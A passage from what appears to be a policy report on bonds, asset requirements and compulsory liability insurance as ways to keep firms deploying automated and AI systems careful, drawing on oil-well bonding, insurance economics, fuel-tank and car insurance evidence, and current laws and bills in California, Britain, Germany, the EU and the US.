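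Small firms also broke fewer rules. Boomhower counted violations of two regulations, one protecting water and one requiring companies to plug inactive wells promptly. Violations per lease fell by 33% among small firms and 25% overall. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69%, or by 51% when compared with Louisiana. The records don't reliably identify the company responsible for a blowout, so this drop is harder to connect to small firms.

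A bond requirement can make a firm more careful or drive a careless firm out of business, and in Texas it did both. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, explains that the price of cover depended on a driller's finances and safety record, and that the firms with the worst records left the market.

A rough calculation suggests that some of the improvement came from firms that stayed. The share of small firms that left was about 8 percentage points higher in 2002 than in 2001. If those extra firms had run 8% of the small firms' leases, they would have needed to commit about 38% of the violations for their departure alone to produce a 33% fall. They were mostly very small and presumably ran less than 8% of the leases, so their record would have had to be even worse.

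The two effects are harder to separate in the orphan-well figures. Firms that left after March 2003 had already managed to get a bond, so the least reliable firms were no longer among them. Boomhower also had to use a 2014 list that omits wells the state had plugged by then. If bond money helped the state plug the later wells sooner, the list would exaggerate the improvement, though Boomhower saw no reason to think the state had favoured those wells.

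These results support using bonds to change both which firms operate risky automated systems and how carefully they operate them. They also suggest that a bond needn't cover the whole harm. Boomhower estimates that an orphan well does about $120,000 of damage, mostly through the risk to groundwater, while plugging one costs the state about $14,300. A bond only has to make plugging the better choice for the firm, because plugging prevents most of the damage.

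### Bonds that cover a fraction of the cost

Texas still has a growing number of orphan wells. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported nearly 8,900 in May 2025, and the total had passed 11,000 by January 2026, according to Peltz (2026), in *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells*. Another 115,000 or so were inactive. (Peltz works for the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for stricter bonding rules.)

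Texas requires only small bonds for oil and gas wells. Oil & Gas Watch reports that the state set the amounts in the early 1990s, while plugging a well there now costs $20,000 to $40,000. The Pulitzer Center (2021) found that bonds had covered only a sixth of the state's clean-up costs in 2015. A small bond may deter a firm with $27,000 of annual revenue, but it will have little effect on a larger one with hundreds of ageing wells.

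The federal government has a similar problem with flat sums. The minimum bond on federal land is $150,000 for one lease, or $500,000 for all of an operator's wells in a state (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2026). NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts typical plugging costs at $20,000 to $180,000 a well, so $500,000 would pay for 25 of the cheapest wells or fewer than three of the most expensive. Federal officials can ask for more if an operator has a history of violations or unusually high costs. Otherwise an operator with 200 wells can add another without increasing its bond, and once it has abandoned enough wells to lose the $500,000, the bond gives it no reason to plug the rest. Taxpayers have made up much of the difference, and Congress set aside $4.7 billion for old wells in the 2021 infrastructure law.

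Companies can also put off the plugging that a bond is meant to cover. Oil & Gas Watch describes wells passing from well-funded drillers to smaller firms and eventually to someone who can't afford to plug them. In Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026), analysts and environmental groups say they have heard claims that companies report the bare minimum of production to avoid plugging. When asked about one landowner's lease, the regulator's spokesman said all the wells on it were producing.

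A 2025 Texas law is meant to prevent some of this delay. Wells more than 25 years old may not stay inactive for more than 15 years unless the operator gets an extension or has an approved plan to close them by 2040. Enforcement starts in September 2027. The state's main oil and gas association welcomed the law. Smaller producers were more worried about the expense, though The Texas Tribune's *A Republican effort to set deadlines to plug orphan wells in Texas* (2025) reports that industry leaders mostly told lawmakers their members could comply.

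### What drillers say about larger bonds

Peltz reports that New Mexico went further in 2026 and now requires a $150,000 bond for each well at high risk of abandonment, and for every well run by an operator with too many risky ones. Utah also ties its bonds to risk, based on a company's production and the number of wells it might abandon.

Arscott had argued against New Mexico's plan. In one of his examples, the bond for an operator with five productive wells and five marginal ones would rise from $50,000 to $1.5 million. If the operator had to post cash, its yearly cost at 10% would rise from $5,000 to $150,000. He expected companies to plug wells that could still make money, and some small operators to leave the state.

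The Texas evidence supports his claim that firms would leave. It gives less support to his claim that the state would waste oil, because larger firms took over most of the production that small firms gave up. But New Mexico's bonds are much larger than the old Texas ones, so the effect on small firms could be larger too.

Arscott also objects to using a single figure, $150,000, for wells that differ so much. New Mexico recently spent between $31,000 and $778,000 to plug a well. The average was $163,000 in the 2024 fiscal year, which makes $150,000 look reasonable, but Arscott points out that the state plugs the worst wells first and pays 10% to 15% more than companies do. A bond based on each well's depth and condition would be fairer, if regulators could estimate the cost accurately enough.

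Arscott's other main argument is that operators did about 95% of the plugging and clean-up in New Mexico themselves. He credits the threat of fines, lost permits and a bad reputation, which together can cost an operator far more than its bond. That is convincing for companies that plan to stay in business, but much less so for one that is about to close. The 95% also leaves out wells that nobody has plugged yet. Arscott adds that New Mexico has rarely pursued forfeited bonds, and a bond won't deter an operator that expects the state not to claim it.

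Opportune (2026), a consultancy whose study makes the offshore industry's case, argues that taxpayers have lost very little on abandoned wells and that bonds for the full cost would be out of proportion to the risk. Past losses may well have been small, but federal offshore rules also keep earlier owners of a lease liable for the wells they sold, so a large oil company often pays when a small successor fails. The equivalent for automation would be to keep a hospital liable for its contractor, and the contractor could then safely post a smaller bond.

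### California's $5 million for autonomous vehicles

California already requires manufacturers to show, before they test autonomous vehicles, that they can pay $5 million in court judgments for injury, death or property damage. This requirement is in the rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. A manufacturer can use insurance, a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance, but not a cash deposit in place of the bond. The 2024 text of the California Code of Regulations' *Section 227.10* accepted bonds only from sureties licensed in the state. The new rules also allow certain out-of-state insurers that specialize in unusual risks.

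California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* offers the same three choices to a manufacturer that moves from testing to ordinary use. The manufacturer has to provide this proof in addition to the proof for testing. The surety becomes liable if the manufacturer fails to pay a final judgment, so a victim may have to win in court and then wait to see whether the company pays.

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Surety Bond* (2021), the form used for testing, limits the surety's total liability for all claims to $5 million. If the surety cancels the bond, it remains liable for anything that happened before the cancellation.

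The $5 million requirement is low for a business that can injure many people. Cruise's settlement with a single pedestrian was roughly twice as large. The amount also doesn't grow with the fleet, a weakness it shares with a statewide bond for oil wells. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that the new rules opened California's roads to heavy autonomous trucks. The testing requirement for these trucks is still $5 million, and it doesn't rise when a company removes the human test driver.

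For the $20 million firm, an additional $5 million of the owners' money would raise the effective exposure to $25 million. Review would then be worth $375,000 a year, well short of its $1 million cost. A surety bond would have the same effect if the surety charged the firm for the full difference in risk. Self-insurance would add nothing, because the firm would only be proving that it has money it could already lose. California's requirement helps pay victims of ordinary crashes, but it gives a firm this size little extra reason to keep human oversight.

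### Designing a bond for deployers

A few researchers have proposed something similar for AI more generally. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a system in which people affected by an AI agent help decide whether it may run. The deployer posts a bond and loses money from it when someone verifies that an authorized agent has done harm. The deployer's liability is capped at the bond as long as the agent stays within its authorized limits, and is uncapped if the agent exceeds them. The cap is meant to attract deployers, and a firm that posts a large bond also shows that it trusts its own system.

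That limit could make matters worse if the bond is too small. With a $5 million bond, the firm in the example would have $5 million at stake instead of $20 million, and review would be worth $75,000 a year instead of $300,000. The bond would have to be about $67 million for review to pay for itself. Unlimited liability outside the authorized limits doesn't help much, since a firm with $20 million can't lose more than that.

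Clients might instead ask for a bond in their contracts, but courts often refuse to enforce an agreed payment that is far larger than the interest it protects. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that researchers are wrong to treat this limit as fixed when clients are paying for people who can take over from the AI. A bond required by statute would avoid most of this difficulty, but the money would be no easier to raise.

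Changing what triggers the payment may be cheaper. Oil companies lose their bonds for failing to plug a well, even if the well hasn't polluted anything. A deployer could lose its bond for failing to provide human review, whether or not an accident follows. Dropping review saves the $20 million firm $700,000 a year after allowing for its own expected losses. If it would forfeit $5 million when an inspector found no proper review, a 14% annual chance of detection would be enough to make it keep the reviewers.

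The surety would also face much less risk. The firm would still have most of its $20 million when it lost the bond, so the surety could expect to recover the $5 million and could charge a modest fee. A $5 million fine would deter this firm about as well, because it could afford to pay. The bond is more useful against a contractor with almost no assets, which could ignore a fine.

Inspectors would have to check more than the number of reviewers, since a firm could keep its staff but rush them. Inspectors could plant known errors in the material under review and count how many the reviewers catch, though a firm that learned when to expect the test could prepare for it.

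Regulators would also need to decide how long to hold the money. An oil company can get its deposit back once someone confirms that the well is plugged, but an autonomous system has no equivalent moment. If a screening program wrongly turns away patients, the harm may not appear until years after the hospital stops using the program. Holding a $5 million deposit for six more years would cost the firm $3 million at 10% a year, without compounding. A bond against missed reviews could be returned much sooner, because an inspector can check the records as soon as the system shuts down.

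The cause of harm is easier to establish for an oil well than for an automated decision, because a well stays in one place and usually has a registered operator. When an automated decision harms someone, the developer may blame the deployer's settings, and the deployer may blame the software or the person who used it. California deals with part of this problem for autonomous vehicles by defining a recorder that stores technical data from the 30 seconds before a collision. A bond for a hospital's triage program would need a comparable record of what the program recommended, who reviewed it and how long they took. If the hospital lost that record, the law could presume that nobody had reviewed the decision.

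## When compulsory insurance reduces risk

Unlike a cash deposit, insurance doesn't require a firm to provide the full sum upfront. But insurance also creates moral hazard, which can make the firm less cautious.

The worry that insurance makes firms less careful makes sense for a firm that could pay for all the harm it might do. A judgment-proof firm, which could not, already leaves most of the loss to its victims, and compulsory insurance makes it pay for some of that loss through its premium. Whether insurance also makes the firm more careful depends on whether the premium falls when the firm takes more care.

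### A premium for harm that no court could collect

Shavell uses the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but without insurance he expects to pay only $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium (one equal to the insurer's expected payments) is $5,000, which he can afford even though he could not pay $500,000 after an accident.

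The premium affects whether a person takes the risk at all. If the activity is worth $3,000 to them, they will go ahead if they can do so uninsured, but not if they have to pay $5,000 for cover.

Insurance can also affect how careful he is. Suppose he could lower the chance of harm from 1% to 0.9%. Without insurance, this is worth $100 to him. If he has $500,000 of cover and the insurer notices the improvement, his premium falls by $500. He also has about $95,000 of his own left to lose, so the precaution is worth nearly $600 to him, which is still less than the $1,000 it is worth to everyone together.

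Laws of this kind usually let people count their own money towards the requirement. If y is a person's assets, π the premium, c the cover and z the amount the law demands, the rule is

y − π + c ≥ z

Shavell shows that if the insurer can see how much care people take, anyone who has to buy cover will choose the level of care x that minimizes

x + p(x)·z

where p(x) is the chance of an accident. The person's own assets have dropped out of the formula. Someone with $100,000 now behaves like someone with z to lose, and if z equals the full harm, he takes exactly the right amount of care.

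### When the insurer can't see how careful people are

*On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) gives the example of a $1,000 safety device that lowers the chance of a $100,000 loss from 10% to 7%. The device prevents $3,000 of expected harm, so people should buy it. A person with only $20,000 won't, because he can't lose more than that, and the device saves him only $600 on average. If he has to buy full cover from an insurer who checks for the device, having it cuts his premium from $10,000 to $7,000, so he buys it. If the insurer doesn't check, he pays $10,000 either way and gains nothing from buying the device.

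Insurers often deal with this by leaving part of the loss with the customer. Someone who can afford to pay might buy only $60,000 of cover and bear the other $40,000 himself. The device is then worth $1,200 to him, so he buys it even without an inspection, and the insurer can safely charge the lower rate. This doesn't work for the person with $20,000, because the device would save him only $600 even if he bore as much of the loss as he could.

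Insurance can make people less careful in two ways. The first is ordinary moral hazard. A person with $200,000 who might owe $100,000 has only $20,000 to lose once he buys $80,000 of cover. The second is that the premium reduces the wealth he has at stake. If he might owe $1 million, an accident would ruin him with or without $500,000 of cover, but paying a $30,000 premium leaves him with $170,000 to lose instead of $200,000, and so slightly less reason to be careful.

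An insurer that can't check in advance might check after an accident and refuse to pay if the customer was careless. Shavell points out that this can work as well as checking beforehand, but he is discussing people who can pay for the harm themselves. A firm that will lose everything in the accident anyway loses nothing more if the insurer refuses the claim, and the victims go unpaid. Raising the premium after a claim has the same weakness, since a bankrupt firm won't renew its policy. Both methods are more useful for accidents that the firm would survive.

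### Insurance or a minimum level of assets

A government could instead impose an asset requirement, which lets people take part only if they have enough money of their own. Shavell proves that if insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement does better than the best asset requirement. In his model, an asset requirement keeps poor people out but doesn't make anyone more careful, while an insurance requirement lets many of them in and gives them a reason to take care.

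If insurers can't observe care, either an asset requirement or compulsory insurance may be better. Suppose an activity has a 10% chance of doing $100,000 of harm, however careful people are. (Shavell gives no units, so the dollars are illustrative.) A third of people gain $15,000 from it and should take part, while the rest gain $5,000 and shouldn't. The best asset requirement is $50,000, just high enough to discourage the second group, but it also shuts out people in the first group who have less. Compulsory full cover costs $10,000, so anyone with $10,000 can take part, and only those who gain $15,000 will want to.

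In his opposite example, spending $2,490 on a precaution lowers the chance of the same harm from 15% to 10%. A person with $50,000 and no insurance would take the precaution because it is worth $2,500 to him. If the person had to pay a premium of about $3,700, he would have about $46,300 left to lose, so the precaution would be worth only about $2,300 and he would stop taking it. These figures are very close, so the example shows that insurance can do worse than an asset requirement, but not that it usually will.

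When insurers can't observe how careful their policyholders are, there is a case for banning insurance so that policyholders' own money stays at risk. Some governments ban insurance against criminal fines. A ban wouldn't help much with the $20 million firm from earlier sections, which drops human review even when it is uninsured.

### Why full cover may be too much

Shavell finds that the best insurance requirement may be for less than the whole harm. Full cover for a 1% chance of $1 million of harm costs $10,000. Someone with $8,000 can't pay that, even if the activity is worth $12,000 to him and he ought to go ahead. His gain might be a pleasure he can't sell, or money that will arrive only later.

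This matters less for companies, which can often borrow against future profits. Shavell therefore favours full cover for firms that endanger outsiders, provided that insurers can see how careful they are. A start-up that no bank will lend to may be closer to the person with $8,000. If insurers can't see how careful a firm is, full cover may be too much even for an established one, because it weakens the firm's reasons to be careful.

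The need to compensate victims is a separate argument for full cover. Shavell is cautious about this argument because lawsuits are an expensive way to get money to victims. He cites a 2002 estimate that American victims received only 42% of what defendants paid.

### The $20 million firm with $80 million of cover

In the running example, human review costs $1 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 2% to 0.5%. If the law makes the firm buy $80 million of cover in addition to its own $20 million, the insurer would expect to pay out $1.6 million a year without review and $400,000 with it.

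| Cost to the firm per year | Insurer sees care, no review | Insurer sees care, review | Insurer can't see care, no review | Insurer can't see care, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | $1.6 million | $0.4 million | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Firm's own expected loss | $0.4 million | $0.1 million | $0.4 million | $0.1 million |
| Cost of review | none | $1.0 million | none | $1.0 million |
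| Total | $2.0 million | $1.5 million | $2.0 million | $2.7 million |

If the insurer can see whether the firm keeps review, it charges $1.2 million a year less when the firm does. Review also reduces the firm's own expected losses by $300,000, so the firm keeps it, because it saves $1.5 million in total and costs $1 million.

If the insurer can't tell, it has to assume the worst and charge $1.6 million either way. The firm saves $700,000 a year by dropping review, as it did without insurance. (Slightly more, in fact. The premium leaves the firm $18.4 million to lose, so review is worth $276,000 instead of $300,000.)

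A discount of $700,000 would be enough to make review worth its cost to the firm, so the insurer could miss two-fifths of the true difference in risk and the firm would still have reason to review. If the premium fully reflected the risk, the law could create the same incentive by requiring about $47 million of cover instead of $80 million, but victims of an accident would then be $33 million short.

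Compulsory insurance can help with the activity problem even when the insurer can't observe review. The system in the earlier example earned $1 million a year before the costs of review and accidents. With compulsory cover, the firm would have to pay at least $1.5 million a year, so it would shut the system down, which is the right result. If the system earned $1.8 million instead, it would be worth running with review, and the firm would do so if its insurer could observe the review. If the insurer couldn't, the firm would face costs of at least $2 million and shut down a useful system.

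The $50 million deposit described earlier avoids this problem for firms that can afford it, because it makes review worthwhile whether or not anyone is monitoring them.

### Care that limits the size of the harm

Shavell assumes that care makes accidents less likely, but some precautions instead limit the damage once an accident has started. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, rework his model for these precautions and find that people with too little money take no care at all, rather than just less care.

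Suppose an autonomous system has a 2% chance of failing each year, whatever anyone does. An automatic cut-off that costs $400,000 a year would limit the harm from a failure to $40 million instead of $100 million. It is worth having because it prevents $1.2 million of expected harm a year. But a firm with only $20 million gains nothing from it, because liability for either amount would ruin the firm.

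A firm with $50 million could pay the $40 million but still wouldn't buy the cut-off. With it, the firm's expected costs are $1.2 million a year ($400,000 for the cut-off and $800,000 for accidents). Without it, they are $1 million. In Kim and Koh's formula, a firm takes care only if its assets are at least

h(x\*) + x\*/p

where x\* is the right amount to spend on care, h(x\*) the harm that remains and p the chance of an accident. Here that comes to $40 million + $400,000 ÷ 0.02, or $60 million. A regulator who asked firms to hold $40 million, enough to pay for an accident at a careful firm, would get careless firms. If the damage they do is bad enough, the best policy may be to exclude every firm below the threshold. Shavell's model always lets in at least some people who couldn't pay for the full harm.

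Kim and Koh find that insurance improves matters here too, but their assumptions remove much of the difficulty. Their policies pay a fixed sum after any accident, so the insured person keeps whatever he saves by limiting the harm. An ordinary liability policy pays only for the harm done. If the $20 million firm had $40 million of cover that paid after its own money ran out, the cut-off would save the insurer $400,000 a year and the firm nothing. The firm could break even only if the insurer knew about the cut-off and passed on all of the saving. An insurer can, however, test a cut-off more easily than a reviewer's attention.

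### Leaking fuel tanks

Underground tanks at petrol stations show how much risk-based premiums can achieve. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency required tank owners to prove they could pay for leaks, usually with at least $1 million of cover per leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that provided this cover at the same price however likely a station's tanks were to leak, so an owner with old steel tanks had little financial reason to replace them.

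By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois rescued its fund with a higher petrol tax. Michigan closed its fund, and station owners had to buy private insurance, which cost less for stations with safer equipment. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) uses 14 years of station-level records to compare Michigan with neighbouring states that kept their funds. The share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% in Michigan relative to its neighbours. That comes to more than 3,000 leaks avoided in eight years and about $400 million saved in clean-up costs. Owners did this mainly by closing or replacing tanks before they leaked.

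Researchers often struggle to tell whether insurance makes people careless or careless people buy more insurance. That was less of a problem here, because the state funds were such a good deal that safe and risky owners alike used them wherever they could. Michigan also expected more trouble from its tanks than other states did from theirs, so leaks there were unlikely to fall anyway. Owners with private insurance may have had more reason to hide a leak, which would exaggerate the improvement, but failing to report one could cost them $11,000 a day.

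Owners in all these states had to have cover, so the study offers little evidence on whether compulsory insurance is better than none, but a good deal on how insurers should price it. The tank owners were also firms of a kind that fines often fail to deter. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) point out in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that small owners can escape a fine by declaring bankruptcy.

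The effect presumably depended on how easy tanks are to inspect. An insurer can find out how old a tank is, what it is made of and whether it has a good leak detector. None of these changes much between inspections, whereas a deployer can double its reviewers' workload overnight.

### Compulsory car insurance and road deaths

Car insurers traditionally knew a driver's age and record but not how carefully she drove. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, looked for the resulting moral hazard in all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Most states made car insurance compulsory during those years, at different times.

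The laws cut the share of drivers without insurance by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 12.9%. Cohen and Dehejia used the laws to isolate changes in insurance unrelated to how dangerous the roads already were. They estimate that each one-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers led to about 2% more road deaths. The version published in 2004 reaches the same general conclusion, that insurance makes drivers less careful and causes more deaths.

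The size of that effect is doubtful. If it were right, the laws should have raised deaths by about 5%, but the direct comparison doesn't clearly show this. In one version deaths fell slightly after a state adopted compulsory insurance, and in another they rose slightly, and both changes could be due to chance. Deaths rose clearly only when the researchers accounted separately for the rules enforcing the laws, which were associated with fewer deaths. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully once it was illegal, which offset some of the harm. They may be right, but then the laws affected safety in ways other than by changing how many people had insurance, which makes the 2% figure harder to trust.

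*On the Road Again*, a later study of American states from 1982 to 2006, similarly found that road deaths were higher where states had raised the minimum cover that drivers had to buy.

Cohen and Dehejia found a clearer effect for no-fault laws, which made drivers claim from their own insurers after most accidents and limited their right to sue each other. These laws raised deaths by about 6%, because careless drivers had less to fear from a lawsuit. Drivers' behaviour seems to have changed when they stood to lose less money, even though they could be hurt or killed in a crash, whereas the managers of a firm that runs an autonomous system may face no physical danger.

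### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers the costs of data breaches and other attacks on computer systems, is a closer comparison for automation than car or fuel tank insurance. It grew after California passed a law in 2002 that made companies tell people when someone stole their data, which led to lawsuits. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. Supporters hoped insurers would use their claims records to learn which protections worked, then give discounts to companies that adopted them.

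Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that this never happened. Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid the same as before. They relied on long questionnaires to judge a customer's defences. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) even if some old accounts didn't have it turned on.

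Insurers had several reasons for not looking more closely. Companies kept many attacks secret, so insurers had few reliable figures, and attackers changed their methods as defences improved. Insurers did not foresee the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums. Customers and brokers also disliked intrusive inspections, and an insurer that insisted on one could lose business to a rival that didn't.

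The lawyers whom insurers provided after an attack sometimes made the problem worse. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that these lawyers might not want a written record of which protections had failed, because people suing the company could use it. Without that record, the insurer lacked the information it needed to set better premiums. Avoiding the record helped customers limit what they had to pay for an attack but did little to prevent the next one.

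Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more favourable, crediting nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard in the 2010s. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers often demanded it, but doubt that insurers could tell which protections mattered most or make sure customers kept them working. Neither source compares similar companies with and without cyber insurance, so the evidence is much weaker than for fuel tanks. Insurers may have prevented some attacks, but they fell far short of what the government had hoped for in 2012.

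### What insurers need in order to reduce risk

Trout accepts that insurers often fail in these ways, but gives two conditions under which they succeed. The first is that there is a problem for insurance to correct. A firm might be judgment-proof, its founders might be too optimistic, or competition might push it to neglect safety. If the firm already has good reasons to be careful, insurance can only weaken them. Trout therefore expects insurers to do the most good with rare, very large accidents that harm outsiders, and less with products that injure their own buyers.

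Compulsory insurance reduces risk only when insurers do enough to outweigh the moral hazard they create. They can charge each customer according to its risk, leave it with part of the loss, inspect it, or refuse to cover it until it changes its practices. They can also pay for research that no single customer would fund. Car insurers, for example, support an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. They may therefore have made cars much safer while also making drivers slightly more careless.

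Trout says that whether insurers do any of this depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the market. He thinks it also helps to make firms pay whether or not they were at fault, because they then gain less from hiring good lawyers. No-fault rules for cars did nearly the opposite, since they protected drivers from lawsuits. He recommends that a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, cover the few largest AI developers against catastrophes. The law would stop a developer from meeting the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary.

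Trout disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff less than their papers' titles suggest. Like them, he doesn't expect much from a market like cyber insurance, where insurers sold policies to a huge variety of companies and competed hard for customers. He thinks a broad requirement with low limits would be the worse choice for AI. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may learn to predict self-driving car crashes, which are public and leave plenty of evidence. They are much more doubtful about chatbots and AI agents, whose mistakes are easier to hide and harder to trace.

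The main disagreement is over whether any insurer could become good enough at judging the safety of advanced AI. Schwarcz and Wolff think the technology changes too fast and too few people agree on what makes it safe. They would rather have governments require tests, audits and reports of harm. A reply from the Institute for Law & AI, by an employee of the company Trout works for, describes many start-ups trying to help insurers price these risks, but leaves open whether their checks will become a formality. Requiring firms to report harm would help in either case, because insurers could also use the reports to set premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff themselves think earlier reporting of cyberattacks would have produced a stronger insurance industry.

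Most deployers resemble the customers of cyber insurers more than Trout's handful of giant developers, because there could be thousands of them, using different systems for different jobs. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers today can't see which AI models their customers run, or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. The $20 million firm is therefore in the right-hand half of the table, where it pays $1.6 million for cover and drops review.

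Moving it to the left-hand half would be worth some expense. Review saves $500,000 a year more than it costs, so an insurer could spend almost that much each year on checking the reviewers' work and the firm would still gain. Cyber insurers found that customers wouldn't accept inspections, but many of those customers had little to gain from them. A firm that can cut its premium by $1.2 million has a good reason to accept them, while one legally required to carry only $5 million of cover could save at most $75,000 and might reasonably prefer the questionnaire.

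## Compulsory cover for autonomous systems: laws, bills and the insurance market

Britain and Germany already require insurance for self-driving cars. Both could rely on an existing insurance market, because almost every car already needed liability cover. For other autonomous systems, lawmakers have focused more on who should be liable than on whether that party could pay.

### Self-driving cars in Britain and Germany

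Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, people hurt by an insured car that causes an accident while driving itself can claim directly from its insurer. This includes the person in the driving seat, and nobody has to prove that the car was defective. There is no limit for injuries, and the limit for property damage is £1.2 million, the same as for ordinary motor insurance. An owner who neglected to install a safety-critical software update may lose their own claim, but the insurer must still pay other victims.

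The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker. Under the 2018 act, anyone who was liable to the victim is also liable to the insurer, so the insurer has to show that the maker sold a defective product or was negligent. That may be hard. CSIS, citing the Ada Lovelace Institute, reports that British law mostly does not count AI as a product. But unlike a victim, who usually knows about only one crash, an insurer can compare hundreds.

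The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the company behind a self-driving system answer to a safety regulator, and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for most driving offences. Victims still claim from the motor insurer first. CSIS also describes the act as making manufacturers strictly liable for cars in self-driving mode, which is misleading.

In Germany a car's keeper, who runs it and pays for its upkeep, must insure it and is liable for accidents even if nobody was at fault. Since 2017 the limits on that liability have been twice as high for automated driving as for ordinary driving, at €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property. The ordinary minimum cover for injuries is only €7.5 million, though most German motor policies offer far more. An insurer that has paid a victim can claim against the car's maker, but it has to prove a defect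 or a fault.

A German law of 2021 allows driverless cars on approved routes if a human "technical supervisor" can remotely switch the car off or approve a manoeuvre. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor's liability.

Both countries put the duty to insure on whoever runs the car, the deployer. California's $5 million requirement falls on manufacturers instead, though a robotaxi company may be both manufacturer and deployer.

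Britain's recovery rule also avoids the contractual caps on liability that deployers of other AI systems face. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms. Suppose the $20 million firm in the running example pays $200,000 a year for the model behind its system. After a $100 million accident, it could recover at most $200,000 from the developer under such a contract, and an insurer claiming in the firm's place would normally get no more. A British motor insurer takes over the victim's claim instead, and the cap does not limit that claim because the victim never signed the contract.

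### The European Parliament's proposal of 2020

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to require insurance for all high-risk AI. The Parliament's text would have made two kinds of operator strictly liable and required both to carry insurance. The "frontend" operator controls the system's use and benefits from it, as a deployer does. The "backend" operator defines the system's features and provides data and continuing support, as many developers do.

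The proposed limits were low. Operators would have owed at most €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage and certain other serious losses. Each limit covered everyone harmed by the same operation of a system, so victims would have had to share the money if their combined claims exceeded it.

Under this scheme, a $100 million accident would have exposed the $20 million firm to claims of at most €3 million. Human review would then have been worth only about €45,000 a year to the firm, far less than it costs. Victims could still have sued under product liability law and on some other grounds, so the firm might have had more at stake. The Parliament kept the limits low partly because it feared that uncertainty would make premiums prohibitively expensive. The low limits would have made cover easier to buy but done little to deter this firm.

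The Commission did not propose compulsory insurance. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made it easier for victims to prove fault in court, but CSIS reports that the Commission formally withdrew it in July 2025. The EU passed a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, which treats software and AI systems as products and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defects but does not require them to carry insurance.

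### Who would be liable under American bills

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better. But courts have not settled whether the developer or the deployer pays when an AI system causes harm, and lawsuits deter only companies that could pay the damages. The bills that have attracted the most attention mainly address who should pay.

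Several of them concern developers:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, says that it would take an amendment to connect this to insurance.
- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act was still a draft in October 2026, when Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm.
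- A New York bill, which BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) shows in committee in January 2026, would make developers of large models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who weren't using them.
- An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would do nearly the opposite. It would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" provided, among other things, that they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill was still in a state senate committee in April 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

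Other bills also cover deployers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft from March that would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. Under the AI LEAD Act of 2025, deployers could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without permission. They could also ask a court to drop them from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). That condition accounts for the judgment-proof problem only among developers. If the developer can't pay, the victim still has a claim against the deployer, but the deployer may be unable to pay too.

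State bills vary just as much. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes some that would make developers and deployers jointly liable and others that would protect companies with approved risk-management practices. Some would make businesses that deploy customer-service chatbots pay for losses the chatbots cause by giving false information.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws passed in California, New York and Illinois as being about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which is a different approach from compulsory insurance. The current Congress ends in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

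### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

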